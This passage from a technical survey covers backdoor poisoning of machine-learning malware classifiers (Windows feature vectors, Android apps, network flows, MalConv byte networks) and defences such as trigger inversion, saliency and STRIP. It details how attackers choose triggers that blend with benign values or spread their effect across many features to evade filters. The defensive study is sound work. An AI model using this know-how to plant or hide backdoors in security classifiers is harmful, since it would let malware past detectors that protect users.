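They first discarded 2,316 features because it is very hard to edit a program so that a hash bin takes a particular value. Not all of the 2,316 can be hash bins, since EMBER also counts each of the 256 byte values directly. They then removed features such as the number of sections, which rises whenever someone adds a writable section. They could set the remaining features without creating contradictions.

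Even these 17 features do not work in every file. If the trigger includes a particular file size, a program that is already larger cannot carry it. This caused more than 90% of the failures when the researchers tried to put triggers into 100 benign and 100 malicious programs. Of the malware they managed to modify, 61% to 66% still behaved maliciously in a sandbox. They estimate that an attacker could use up to 75% of benign files and 47% of malware.

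A defender who builds candidate triggers into real malware should therefore measure their success rate only on files that can carry them. If only 47 files in 100 can carry the attacker's trigger and the defender counts the other 53 as failures, even a perfect trigger has a success rate of 47%, which is below the 99% that Neural Cleanse requires.

Constrained triggers also tend to be weaker. In an attack on a tree ensemble with 1% of the training data poisoned, the best unconstrained trigger, which used eight features, got more than 97% of malware past the classifier. A trigger limited to the 17 features that can be changed without breaking the program, and computed only from the model's outputs, got about 55% past it. With 2% poisoned, constrained attacks did about as well as unconstrained ones at 1%. DeBackdoor's 95% threshold would miss the trigger that succeeded about 55% of the time.

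### Apps that can only gain features

Removing part of an Android app may break it, so researchers usually allow only additions. In a Drebin vector, an addition can turn a 0 into a 1 but not the reverse. If *r* is the vector of the added material, the modified app has the vector

*x*′ = *x* ∨ *r*,

where ∨ gives 1 if either vector has a 1 in that position. An app that already has the CAMERA permission gains nothing from a trigger that adds it.

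Allowing the search only to add features simplifies it considerably. Neural Cleanse looks for a mask and a pattern, but in an add-only search every value in the pattern is 1, so only the mask remains to be found. The restriction also eliminates a large group of false triggers, which work by removing incriminating features. An unrestricted search may find that setting SEND_SMS and a few suspicious system calls to 0 makes most malware look benign. The classifier is right to label those vectors benign, because an app without these features could not do what the malware does.

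For a linear classifier with independent features, the defender can find the smallest add-only trigger by adding absent features in order, starting with the most negative weight. Suppose the features absent from all the malware samples include five with weights of −1.2, −0.9, −0.8, −0.3 and +0.4, and the defender needs to lower every score by 2.5. The first two features lower each score by 2.1 and the first three by 2.9, so the smallest trigger has three features. If adding the third feature also brings in the one with weight +0.4, the reduction falls to 2.5, which is just enough, but another side effect that raised the score would make the trigger fail.

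A monotonic classifier also rules out add-only triggers, because adding a feature can raise its malware score but never lower it. Pierazzi and colleagues cite a 2018 test of this idea on Windows malware, in which detection fell by 13% on average and there were many false alarms. They also suggest that an attacker might get around such a classifier by starting with a harmless app and adding a small amount of malicious code.

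Which features an attacker can add depends on his tools. Severi, Meyer and colleagues restricted their triggers to permissions and hardware requests, which make up 309 of the 10,000 features in Yang and colleagues' dataset. Yang and colleagues instead inserted working code from benign apps where it would never run, which let them add 2,171 features of all types. They attribute some of the features they could not add to limitations of their software, so the number could grow. They chose the wider range partly because it makes the trigger harder for a defender to search for.

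### One connection, many statistics

In flow records, side effects follow from simple arithmetic. The classifier in *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, by Severi, Boboila and colleagues, receives summary statistics for all the connections from one machine to one port in a 30-second window. If the attacker adds a connection with *p* packets, then in that group

- the number of connections rises by 1,
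- the packet total rises by *p*,
- the packet maximum becomes *p* if *p* is larger than the old maximum,
- the packet minimum becomes *p* if *p* is smaller than the old minimum.

The same happens to the statistics for bytes and duration, and the counts for the connection's protocol and end state each rise by 1. Contacting a new outside address also raises the machine's address count, which appears in the vector of every group from that machine in the window. One connection to port 22 can thus alter the vector for port 443. (A trigger hidden only in the contents of packets would leave all these statistics unchanged.)

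An attacker who can add connections but not remove or modify existing ones can only raise the counts, totals and maximums and lower the minimums, so he cannot give every group the same values. An added connection with 60 packets sets the maximum to 60 in a group of short connections, but a group that already contains a connection with 500 packets keeps its maximum of 500. The packet total differs in almost every group. The attacker adds the same connection each time, but a Neural Cleanse pattern consists of fixed values, so it cannot exactly represent this trigger or CatBack's.

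### An impossible record

Suppose malware on a laptop opens three connections to one port within a window. The connections have 4, 6 and 10 packets and carry 400, 900 and 2,700 bytes, respectively. The classifier's score for the group is +2.0, where positive scores mean "malicious".

In an invented example, an attacker has planted a backdoor whose trigger is an additional connection with 60 empty packets that ends in a reset. The classifier has learned to subtract 1.3 from its score for a packet maximum of 60 and 1.2 for a reset connection. It has also learned from ordinary traffic to subtract 2.6 for a very large packet total and add 3.0 for a very large byte total, which may indicate data theft.

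| Statistic | Original | Unconstrained search | The same total in real traffic | Constrained search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connections | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Connections reset | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Packets, total | 20 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 80 |
| Packets, maximum | 10 | 10 | 4,980 | 60 |
| Bytes, total | 4,000 | 4,000 | 203,200 | 6,400 |
| Bytes, maximum | 2,700 | 2,700 | 199,200 | 2,700 |
| **Score** | **+2.0** | **−0.6** | **+2.4** | **−0.5** |

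The unconstrained search selects a change to the packet total alone over the planted trigger, because the trigger requires changing at least two features. But the resulting record is impossible, because it has more packets than bytes, and three connections with at most 10 packets each cannot add up to 5,000 packets.

To reach that total in real traffic, someone would have to add 4,980 packets. A TCP packet normally has at least 40 bytes of headers, so the new connection would have at least 199,200 bytes. The byte total would raise the score by 3.0, more than cancelling the effect of the packets. The classifier would still flag the group, so the trigger found by the unconstrained search is false.

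The constrained search considers only connections that could exist. For each candidate, it chooses a packet count, a byte count at least 40 times as large, and an end state, then recomputes all the statistics. It rejects the connection with 4,980 packets because the score stays positive, and it finds the planted one.

The defender has to know exactly how each feature is computed. In the example, the byte count includes headers. Zeek also has a count that covers only packet contents, and by that count a group of empty packets has more packets than bytes. A rule against such records would then exclude the attacker's trigger.

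### Traffic that looks ordinary

Possible traffic can still look odd, and 60 empty packets followed by a reset might catch an analyst's attention. Severi, Boboila and colleagues therefore designed triggers to be inconspicuous, so that a poisoning campaign would be harder to notice while it was under way. They studied attacks on classifiers that detect malicious communication and on classifiers that identify applications. One of their methods generates triggers with a Bayesian network, a model of which values tend to occur together. Such a network breaks the probability of a record into simpler parts,

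P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = P(*x*₁ | parents of *x*₁) × … × P(*x*ₙ | parents of *x*ₙ),

where the parents of a field are the fields on which it directly depends. The number of bytes might depend on the protocol and the port, for instance, so that 200 bytes is likely for a domain-name lookup and 200 megabytes is very unlikely.

A defender could train a similar Bayesian network on ordinary traffic and penalize improbable candidate triggers during the search. This would remove many odd candidates while keeping triggers that an attacker had made to look ordinary. It would work badly against an attacker who didn't disguise the trigger, because the penalty might remove the real trigger too. The defender would also still need the arithmetic rules to exclude impossible candidates, since a Bayesian network describes only what is likely.

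### Searching over changes to real objects

The definition that Pierazzi and colleagues give for attacks can be adapted to trigger inversion. The defender no longer looks for a mask and a pattern but for a change *T* to real objects that minimizes

average of ℓ(benign, *f*(φ(*T*(*z*)))) + λ · cost(*T*)

over a set of detected malware *z*. Only permitted changes count, and the cost is the number of edits or added connections. Because the formula recomputes the features after each change, it includes the side effects automatically.

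It is safer to apply the constraints during the search than to search without them and then replace the result with the nearest vector that someone could build. Pierazzi and colleagues compare this replacement to projection in optimization, which moves a solution outside the permitted region back to its edge. If the unconstrained search has found the change with the strongest effect, the replacement can at best match it and will often be weaker. The permitted region can also consist of separate parts, and the nearest one need not contain the trigger. In the traffic example, the nearest real record with 5,000 packets leads away from the planted connection.

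The time needed to test a candidate trigger depends on the type of input. For flow records, the defender can add a candidate connection to stored records and recompute the statistics exactly, without sending any traffic. Programs take longer to modify, though Pierazzi and colleagues needed less than 100 seconds for most apps. At one minute per modification, testing 3,000 candidates on 100 apps would take about 200 days on one machine.

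Yang and colleagues reduced the work by preparing a collection of code pieces in advance. They inserted each piece into a minimal app to estimate its side effects, and could then predict its effect on other apps by combining vectors. They had to insert only the final selection into a real app. Extracting the code took 144 hours, but they had to do it only once. A defender could search such a collection too, treating each piece as one possible edit. The predictions are approximate because side effects vary between apps, so the defender would still need to build the best candidates.

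### When the defender guesses wrong

Constraints on which features can change make the search for a trigger much smaller. The 10,000 Android features form about 50 million pairs, the 2,171 features that Yang and colleagues could add form 2.4 million, and the 309 manifest features form about 48,000.

There is some evidence that a correct guess about the attacker's features helps. Yang and colleagues tested MNTD, the detector that learns from reference models, on a backdoor made from the 309 manifest features. They gave its reference models triggers drawn from the same features, and it reached an AUC of 0.86 when it also optimized its test inputs. They did not report how it would have done on this backdoor without the restriction. (Knowing the exact list of 2,171 features did not help MNTD against triggers made for a single malware family.)

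Severi, Meyer and colleagues saw a larger effect when they searched poisoned training data for unusual samples. An outlier detector that used all the features found only about 1% of the poisoned files. When it used only the 32 features most important to the classifier, it found all 6,000 files with triggers assembled from individually chosen values, but it also removed more than 11,000 other benign files. The 32 features were also a guess, based on the assumption that attackers choose influential ones.

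If the defender guesses wrong, the search can miss the backdoor completely. Suppose the defender searches the 309 manifest features, but the attacker has picked two features at random from the 2,171. Even if all 309 are among the 2,171, the defender's set contains both trigger features only 2% of the time. If either is missing, the search may find nothing, or it may find a much larger trigger that looks like the ones found in clean models.

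The limit of 17 Windows features is similarly doubtful, because it reflects what one editing tool could set to exact values in other people's programs. An attacker can add an import and accept whatever value the hash bin takes. As Severi, Meyer and colleagues note, he can also write the software himself and give it the values he wants. A malware author with the source code can make a file smaller, remove a web address or drop a permission he doesn't need, so even the add-only rule may not apply to him.

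It is safer to rule out only changes that no one could make, such as giving a file more writable sections than total sections, and to treat assumptions about the attacker's tools as provisional. The defender can search the small set of features first and then larger ones. Permitting more changes can never make the smallest effective trigger larger, because every candidate from the smaller set remains available. The smallest trigger might have nine features when the search covers 309 features but three when it covers 2,171, so searching only the 309 would be falsely reassuring.

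Trigger reconstruction on clean reference models needs to use the same set of changeable features, since the smallest triggers for clean models also shrink as that set grows. A three-feature trigger among the 2,171 features is suspicious only if clean models require larger triggers under the same rules.

Constraints also don't distinguish planted triggers from natural ones. Pierazzi and colleagues found realizable changes that got malware past unpoisoned classifiers. They tailored those changes to individual apps, so this doesn't show that one small change would work on many. But a natural trigger that does work on many apps may be just as easy to build as a planted one, and a constrained search would return it too.

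## Classifiers that read raw bytes

Many of the difficulties described so far arise because the entries of a feature vector are in no meaningful order and change together when someone edits the program. A classifier that reads raw bytes avoids both problems, since bytes have a definite order and an analyst can change one without changing the rest. The methods developed for images might therefore work better on these classifiers.

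### How MalConv reads a file

*Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017) introduced MalConv, the best-known network of this kind. MalConv reads the first 2 MB of a file, pads shorter files with a special symbol, and then works in four steps.

1. **Embedding.** The network replaces each symbol (256 byte values and the padding) with a list of eight numbers that it learned in training.
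2. **Gated convolution.** It cuts the file into about 4,000 windows of 500 bytes and applies 128 filters to each. A filter computes two weighted sums of the window's numbers. It turns the second into a value between 0 and 1 and multiplies the first by it, so the second sum acts as a gate.
3. **Global maximum.** For each filter, the network keeps only the highest output from any window. If *a*(*c*, *t*) is the output of filter *c* in window *t*, it keeps *h*(*c*) = max over *t* of *a*(*c*, *t*).
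4. **Classification.** A small final network turns the 128 maxima into a probability of malware.

The third step lets an informative piece of code count wherever it appears, because the parts of a Windows program can be in almost any order as long as the pointers between them are correct. Raff and colleagues also tried averaging over the windows, which worked less well because a feature that occurs once in a large file barely changes the average.

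### What the maximum does to gradients

Take an invented file with four windows and a network with two filters:

| | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Window 4 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 0.3 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Filter B | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.4 |

The prediction depends only on the values 2.1 and 1.4, so the gradient is exactly zero for every byte in windows 3 and 4. In the full network, at most 128 windows can hold a maximum, which limits the nonzero gradients to 64,000 bytes, or about 3% of the input. *Classifying Sequences of Extreme Length with Constant Memory Applied to Malware Detection* (Raff, Fleshman and colleagues, 2020) used this sparsity to train MalConv with 116 times less memory.

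The sparsity mostly helps saliency analysis. Added bytes can influence MalConv only through windows that hold a maximum, so listing those windows narrows the search considerably. A trigger that overwrites existing bytes could also work by removing a maximum. But if the trigger occurs twice, the saliency map may mark only one copy, and removing that copy changes nothing because the other takes its place. Integrated gradients gives a less sparse map because it averages the gradients along a straight path from a baseline to the file, and other windows may hold the maxima earlier on the path.

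Zero gradients are a problem for trigger inversion. If the search is building a trigger in window 4 and raises filter A's output there from 0.5 to 1.5, it is closer to a working trigger, but the filter's maximum is still 2.1, so the prediction doesn't change. A search that uses only the classifier's scores can't detect this progress either. A defender who has the network can avoid the problem by reading the filter outputs before the maximum is taken.

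### Bytes and pixels

MalConv has an embedding because closeness between byte values means nothing. A pixel of brightness 116 looks almost the same as one of brightness 117, but in the machine code of ordinary PCs, byte 116 is an instruction to jump if two values are equal, and byte 117 is an instruction to jump if they are not. In text, the same bytes are the letters "t" and "u".

*Activation Analysis of a Byte-Based Deep Neural Network for Malware Classification* (Coull and Gardner, 2019) examined the embedding of a deeper network with five convolutional layers. In the version that detected malware best, the embedding placed most byte values close together, which suggests that they were interchangeable to the network. Thirteen values stood apart, including those for the function-call instruction and the letters "e", "o" and "t". A reconstructed trigger may therefore contain different bytes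 from the attacker's and still have nearly the same effect.

The embedding replaces each byte with several numbers, and gradients can be computed for those numbers but not for the byte itself. This hardly matters for attribution, because SHAP values for the embedded numbers can be added up for each byte, as Coull and Gardner did. Trigger inversion is harder because a gradient search can stop anywhere in the embedding space, where only 256 points correspond to bytes.

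Byte positions in a file are less stable than pixel positions in a photograph, because inserting one byte near the start of a file moves everything after it. MalConv's windows do not overlap, as *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (2018) notes, so the same sequence produces different filter outputs depending on where in a window it begins. A 175-byte trigger placed at random lies within one window about 65% of the time and otherwise straddles two. A defender who copies a suspicious region into other files should keep it at the same offset within a window.

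Neural Cleanse's mask is also poorly suited to files of different lengths because it refers to fixed positions, and position 50,000 may hold code in one file and padding in another. It would be better to search for a sequence in a place that the file format defines, such as the header or the end of the file. However, the network may not read as far as the end. For example, a trigger appended to a 3 MB program has no effect on the original MalConv.

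Some classifiers represent the bytes as rows of grey pixels. *Security through the Eyes of AI* (2025) surveys explanations for these classifiers, including attention maps and highlighted patches. A defender could run SentiNet unmodified on these images. But vertically adjacent pixels are a whole row apart in the file, and the designer chose the row length arbitrarily, so a square patch corresponds to scattered pieces of the program.

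### Fixed and latent triggers

D'Onghia, Di Cesare and colleagues (2023) made the main comparison of triggers for byte-level networks in *Lookin' Out My Backdoor!*. They trained two networks, MalConv and AvastNet, on 250,000 malicious Windows programs from 2015 to 2017 and 250,000 benign ones. They then simulated an update with about 32,000 malware samples from 2018 and as many benign files, some of them poisoned.

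One kind of trigger was a fixed random sequence of bytes, placed at the end of the file or in unused space between sections. The other was a latent trigger, a set of target values for some of the network's internal features, which in MalConv are the 128 maxima. In the example above, a latent trigger might be "filter A at 3.0 and filter B at 2.5". Any bytes that produce those outputs can serve as the trigger, and a 500-byte window has 256⁵⁰⁰ possible contents, so two triggered files need not share a sequence.

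The table gives the best result in each setting, measured as the share of 4,000 triggered malware samples that the network missed.

| Trigger | Network | Labels | Poisoned share | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 175 bytes | MalConv | Changed | 30% | 91% |
| Fixed, 175 bytes | AvastNet | Changed | 30% | 90% |
| Fixed, 2,000 bytes | MalConv | Correct | 30% | 8.5% |
| Fixed, 2,000 bytes | AvastNet | Correct | 5% | 39.4% |
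| Latent, attacker knows the whole network | MalConv | Correct | 0.1% | 100% |
| Latent, attacker knows the architecture and 20% of the training data | MalConv | Correct | 3% | 38% |
| Latent, attacker knows only the architecture | MalConv | Correct | 9% | 32% |

MalConv hardly learned the fixed sequence when the labels were correct, since it missed 4% of the malware even after a clean update. D'Onghia and colleagues suspect that max pooling filtered the sequence out. They chose latent target values above the averages for both malicious and benign files so that max pooling would usually keep them.

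The poisoned shares in the table are hard to interpret. The paper equates 0.1% with 32 files out of 32,000, although the update contained about 64,000, and it equates 3% with 15,000 files. If 15,000 is right, an attacker with partial knowledge would have to supply roughly a fifth of the update, which is much less realistic than supplying 3%.

D'Onghia and colleagues removed the fixed triggers by retraining on a small clean dataset, so they tested detection only on latent ones. They first tried STRIP, which mixes a suspicious input with clean ones and checks whether the prediction stays the same, as it should if a trigger controls it. To mix two programs, they cut both into window-sized pieces and took each piece at random from one or the other. The results for 1,000 triggered and 1,000 clean files overlapped too much to separate them. The mixing may have destroyed the triggers. If the 13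 target values of the strongest trigger came from 13 different windows, a mixture would have only a 1 in 8,192 chance of preserving them all.

They also trained MNTD on 400 reference versions of MalConv, half of them backdoored, but it did no better than guessing. They suspect this was because the reference models had learned only byte-level triggers. They did not run a saliency method or trigger inversion.

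### Looking for a fixed sequence

A fixed byte sequence suits localization because every triggered file contains the same bytes, usually in one or a few windows. The analyst can list the windows of a suspicious file that push most strongly towards "benign" and paste them into known malware to see whether the label flips. This test works more naturally on raw bytes than on feature vectors because bytes added at the end of a program or in unused space generally leave it working. A successful test therefore also shows that the trigger can be placed in a working program. As controls, the analyst can paste in random bytes of the same length and windows from harmless programs.

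Choosing among the windows is harder, because clean networks also respond to bytes that should not matter. Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2019) applied integrated gradients to an unpoisoned MalConv in *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*. A baseline was easier to find than for feature vectors, because a file made entirely of padding represents the absence of a program. A file filled with zero bytes would have been worse, because the network gave it a 20% probability of malware.

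Demetrio and colleagues' attribution maps highlighted the DOS header, a legacy structure at the start of every Windows program. Modern Windows uses only two of its fields. The other file headers together received more attribution than the program's code. The researchers got 52 of 60 malware samples past the network by changing only bytes in the DOS header, although nobody had planted a backdoor in the network.

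*Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* (Perasso, Lozza et al., 2025) measured such effects on 210 malicious and 210 benign files. In MalConv, the unused space between sections received 26% of the attribution in benign files and 9% in malware, while the DOS header received 5% and 7%. The study squared the attributions before summing them. More than half of the attribution fell on the code, which is a more favourable result than the earlier study's, but the sample is small and the two studies aggregated the values differently.

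These are also the easiest places for attackers to put a trigger. A bright spot in the DOS header or in unused space is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor unless a clean network's map of the same file lacks it. Coull and Gardner found a similarly misleading result in their deeper network. In several ransomware files, the strongest evidence for a benign label came from a header field with practically random contents. They concluded that the network was probably detecting the field's presence, because only Microsoft's linker adds it and much malware is built with other tools.

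A defender without a suspicious file would have to search over bytes to reconstruct the sequence. D'Onghia and colleagues tried a similar search to attack an unpoisoned network. They used gradients to find the best trigger in the embedding space and then rounded it to the nearest bytes, but the result worked little better than their random sequences. The falling temperature in DBS was designed to reduce the loss from this rounding. A byte has only 256 possible values, so a 175-byte trigger needs 44,800 weights, far fewer than DBS used for ten words. No one seems to have published a test of DBS on raw bytes.

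### Looking for a latent trigger

A latent trigger may still show up in the saliency map of a single file, because the injected bytes must produce the maximum activations of the relevant filters. An analyst could even transfer the trigger to other malware by copying whole windows and preserving their alignment. But the next triggered file may contain entirely different bytes, so the analyst cannot derive a signature from the finding or search suspicious files for a shared sequence. An inversion method that searches for one sequence also has no unique solution.

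The pattern that stays the same is in the maxima, and a defender could search there, much as FeatureRE searches a network's inner layers. Appending bytes to a file leaves nearly all its existing windows as they were, so the maxima can practically only rise. If *h* is the list of 128 maxima for a malware sample and *T* the list of candidate target values, the triggered file has

*h*′ = max(*h*, *T*),

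taken filter by filter. The defender looks for the *T* that raises the fewest values while making the final network label most malware benign. There are only 128 values to search, and they vary continuously, so the problems with embeddings and alignment disappear.

D'Onghia and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they argue that a defender cannot reverse-engineer their trigger because they chose its features at random. The defender cannot guess the features in advance, but can still search for values that change the prediction. The more serious difficulty is that a clean MalConv also has filters that favour "benign", and raising the values of a few of them might be enough to change the prediction. The defender would again need clean models for comparison, and would have to find bytes that produce the values in *T*.

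### Work from 2025 and 2026

Later experiments weaken the conclusion that fixed sequences fail when labels are correct. *RAMP* (Xin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put a random 96-byte trigger in the DOS header, where its alignment is always the same. With 1% of the training files poisoned, the trigger alone got about 5% of malware past MalConv. Modifying the benign carrier files first, so that the network scored them as suspicious, raised the average over five runs to between 65% and 73%. The same method averaged only about 14% on MalConvGCG, the successor that Raff and colleagues published in 2020. MalConvGCG adjusts the features of each window according to the contents of the whole file, so the same bytes can count for more in one program than in another.

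STRIP also failed to detect these triggers, accepting every triggered file when its threshold was set to reject 5% of clean files. Pruning MalConv and then training it further on clean data lowered the attack success rate only from 95% to 89%, so this attack is harder to remove than the fixed triggers that D'Onghia and colleagues removed easily. Xin and colleagues did not try to locate or reconstruct the trigger, although a fixed sequence at a known position is the easiest case for both methods.

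Better evidence for localization comes from ordinary antivirus software. In *Breaking the Black Box*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) masked parts of malware files and observed when each of 11 products stopped detecting them. In 93% of cases, fewer than 20 bytes were decisive. The researchers could check their results for ClamAV, an open-source scanner, and the bytes they found overlapped the true signature in 97% of the files whose signature they could locate. Masking needs no gradients, so it would also work on a product that returns only a verdict. But these products relied largely on compact signatures, whereas a neural network's verdict may depend on bytes spread more widely through the file.

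Apart from the TrojAI rounds on packers and packets, there seem to be no published tests of saliency-based localization or trigger inversion on poisoned byte-level models. The architecture of byte-level detectors is also changing, with *Bytes to Threats* (2026) using a transformer. A transformer without MalConv's global max pooling would not confine the gradient to a few windows.

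## Triggers made of ordinary or weak features

Saliency methods and trigger inversion both rely on the trigger standing out. An attacker can prevent this by building the trigger from values that harmless programs also have, or by spreading its effect over so many features that no single one matters much.

### A trigger chosen with SHAP

Severi, Meyer and colleagues use SHAP to choose the trigger in their explanation-guided attack. They add up each feature's SHAP values over a whole dataset. A large negative total means the feature generally pushes the classifier's output towards "benign". A large total of absolute values means the classifier relies heavily on the feature, whether towards "benign" or "malicious".

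They compared two kinds of trigger. An independent trigger uses the most influential features and picks a value for each one separately, preferring values that are rare or that have little effect on the classifier's output. Once the trigger has three or four features, no ordinary file matches it, so the classifier can learn to label it benign without misclassifying other files. A combined trigger uses values that push the classifier toward a benign label and already occur together in harmless programs. Even with 32 features, it can match hundreds or thousands of ordinary Windows programs.

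The table shows the share of malware that got past two classifiers when 6,000 of the 600,000 training files (1%) carried the trigger. For the independent kind, the results are for the version that uses values with little influence.

| Features in trigger | Decision trees, independent | Decision trees, combined | Neural network, independent | Neural network, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 46% | | |
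| 8 | 97% | 76% | | |
| 16 | over 99% | over 99% | 63% | 89% |
| 32 | | | 80% | 95% |
| 128 | | | 98% | 99% |

The attacker does not need access to the victim's model. A 16-feature trigger computed on the neural network lowered the decision trees' detection of triggered malware by about 82%, again with 1% of the training data poisoned.

For PDF files and Android apps, the researchers used combined triggers of 30 features and made only changes that kept the files working. With 1.5% of the training data poisoned, 79% of malicious PDFs got past a random forest, although results varied a lot between runs at lower poisoning rates. With 2% poisoned, 57% of Android malware got past Drebin's linear classifier. Drebin's 545,000 features were too many for the attack to handle, so the researchers narrowed them to 991 and computed the SHAP values on a substitute model.

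### Why the explanation looks benign

In a classifier that adds up one term per feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its value and the baseline. Malware with a combined trigger therefore has the same attributions for the trigger features as harmless programs that share those values. In trees and neural networks, interactions between features make the match less exact, but the top-ranked features will still include ordinary properties with ordinary values, whose names give an analyst no reason for suspicion.

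The copy-and-flip test also works less well on such a trigger. Suppose 2,000 of 300,000 harmless programs share the trigger's values. Copying those values from any of the 2,000 into known malware flips as many verdicts as copying them from the triggered file. The triggered file still has a higher flip rate than most harmless programs, but an analyst who investigates every file with a rate that high will also investigate 2,000 harmless ones.

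Comparing a suspect model with a clean one may not expose a combined trigger, because the trigger can work on both. Tian, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities*, reproduced the attack and also tested its triggers on networks trained on clean data. On Windows feature vectors, a combined trigger got 56% of malware past the clean network with four features and 81% with sixteen. On Android vectors, it got 25% past with four features and 99% with 32. The independent triggers had no effect on the clean Windows network. In network traffic, Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues found that triggers designed to resemble ordinary connections also fooled an unpoisoned neural network.

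A combined trigger is thus partly a natural trigger that the attacker has found and then reinforced. Some of the success that Severi, Meyer and colleagues measured on their neural network is probably evasion, since they counted all malware that the clean model had detected before they added the trigger, including any that the trigger would have hidden from the clean model too. Clean malware classifiers therefore have small natural triggers, at least among feature vectors, so a reconstructed trigger made of a few benign-leaning features is weak evidence of a backdoor.

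### How three filters fared

Severi, Meyer and colleagues tried three filters for removing the poisoned files from the training data, each using only the 32 most important features. Clustering searches for tight groups of similar files, and spectral signatures score each file along the main direction in which the data vary. Isolation Forest, the outlier detector mentioned earlier, flags files that a few random splits can separate from the rest. The table gives the results for the decision trees, with 6,000 poisoned files among the 300,000 labelled benign.

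| Filter | Independent trigger: poisoned files removed | Ordinary files removed | Combined trigger: poisoned files removed | Ordinary files removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 3,372 | 93,430 | 1,607 | 115,282 |
| Spectral signatures | 961 | 44,999 | 328 | 45,000 |
| Isolation Forest | 6,000 | 11,480 | 204 | 8,927 |

Clustering did worse than chance against the combined trigger, discarding 27% of the poisoned files and almost 40% of the ordinary ones. But these triggers used only the 17 features that the researchers could set in real programs, and the combined trigger was weak under that restriction. Before any filtering, it got 17% of malware past the decision trees, compared with 44% for the independent trigger.

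### The same features with different values

The sixteen variants that Utomo and colleagues compared also show this trade-off between strength and concealment. Each variant uses one of eight rules for choosing the trigger's values and selects the benign files that carry it either at random or by their similarity to malware. All the variants used the same trigger features and an ensemble of decision trees as the classifier. The results are averages of three runs on each of two sets of Windows programs.

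The table covers six of the rules, with malware-like carrier files. "Found" is the share of poisoned files that an Isolation Forest flagged.

| Values in the trigger | EMBER 2018: attack success | Found | EMBER2024: attack success | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest values | 98% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Common values with little influence | 99% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| 95th percentile of each feature | 94% | 6% | 93% | 29% |
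| Values with little influence that occur together | 79% | 1% | 99% | 10% |
| Combined trigger | 87% | 0% | 72% | 3% |
| Values typical of benign files | 43% | 0% | 67% | 0% |

The strongest triggers are the easiest to filter out, and if the filter removes every poisoned file, the classifier learns no backdoor. Triggers made of the most ordinary values get past the filter but succeed much less often. The rules for choosing values between these two extremes are hard to rank, because some of their results varied by almost 20 percentage points from run to run. For example, Utomo and colleagues recommend values that have little influence and occur together, but on the 2018 data the older combined trigger was stronger and better hidden.

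The researchers counted only triggered malware that a clean model still detected, so these successes come from the backdoor rather than evasion. A backdoor trigger can therefore consist of fairly ordinary values and work most of the time, but its success depends on the carrier files. With randomly chosen carriers, the 95th-percentile trigger succeeded only 46% of the time on the 2018 data and 10% on the newer data. Other recent researchers, including Xin and colleagues, have also turned from the trigger's features to the choice of files to poison.

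The study tested filters for training data, not methods that explain a verdict or reconstruct a trigger. But an analyst with a single suspicious file would have a similar problem. About one file in twenty exceeds the 95th percentile of any given feature, so none of the trigger's values would look strange on its own.

### Thirty features at 0.2 each

A trigger can also escape notice because each of its features has little effect. Suppose an Android classifier adds up the contributions of yes/no features and labels an app malicious if the total is above zero. A malware app scores +5, which includes twelve common features that contribute −0.5 each. The attacker then adds a trigger of 30 features that contribute −0.2 each. Each has a smaller effect than any of the twelve common features, but together they contribute −6 and lower the score to −1.

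An analyst who lists the ten features that push hardest towards "benign" sees only common ones, because the trigger's features rank 13th to 42nd. Suppose the analyst copies the top ten into another malware app that scores +5 and already has four of them. The six new features lower its score by 3, to +2, so the verdict stays the same. Copying the top 42 would flip the verdict, but when so many features are copied, those from many harmless apps would flip it too. For example, if a harmless app has twenty features at −0.5 and the malware already has eight of them, copying the other twelve lowers the score by 6, to −1.

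Some classifiers are likely to spread a trigger's effect in this way without any effort by the attacker. If 30 features always occur together in the poisoned apps, the training data do not show which of them matters. Training a linear classifier usually penalizes the sum of squared weights. One feature with a weight of −6 adds 36 to that sum, whereas thirty features with weights of −0.2 add only 30 × 0.04 = 1.2, so the penalty favors spreading the effect across all 30. Decision trees tend to concentrate the effect on one feature, because once a tree has split on one of the 30, the others add no information about the poisoned apps.

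Trigger inversion is difficult here because it penalizes trigger size. With a penalty of λ per feature, the planted trigger has a total penalty of 30λ, while twelve ordinary features worth 0.5 each produce the same shift of 6 with a penalty of only 12λ. The result depends on how many such ordinary features the malware lacks. In the table below, the classifier also has many weaker benign features worth 0.1 each.

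| Ordinary features worth 0.5 that malware lacks | Smallest trigger, clean classifier | Smallest trigger, backdoored classifier | Planted features in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 or more | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 6 | 36 | 21 | 15 |
| None | 60 | 30 | 30 |

In the first row, the search returns the same twelve features for both classifiers, so comparing the backdoored classifier with a clean one does not reveal the backdoor. Lowering λ would not help, because it would reduce the penalty for including extra features. In the second row, the search finds a noticeably smaller trigger for the backdoored classifier than for the clean one, although it recovers only half of the planted features. Inversion therefore misses a weak, spread-out trigger only if the classifier already has enough strong benign features.

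### Empty regions of feature space

Tian and colleagues studied triggers made of values that hardly any file has. Many features in malware datasets have a huge range but a single crowded region. Most programs have only a few writable sections, for instance, while a handful have dozens. To measure this, the researchers divided each such feature's range into five equal segments and computed the variation ratio

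VR = 1 − *f*ₘ / *N*,

where *f*ₘ is the number of files in the fullest segment and *N* the number of files in all. If 285,000 of 300,000 files lie in one segment, the ratio is 0.05 and the other four segments are nearly empty. A classifier can learn to treat a value in an empty segment as benign at almost no cost, because it has hardly any other files there to get right.

An attacker then needs to poison very few files. When 30 of 300,000 benign Windows files carried a four-feature trigger, more than 99% of malware with that trigger got past a neural network. The same trigger had no effect on a clean network, so the poisoning had created a true backdoor. Yes/no features leave less of the feature space empty. On Android, a four-feature trigger succeeded 47% of the time with ten poisoned apps and 92% with a hundred. A 16-feature trigger succeeded 95% of the time with ten. The attack was much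 less effective on decision trees when the researchers prepared it on a neural network.

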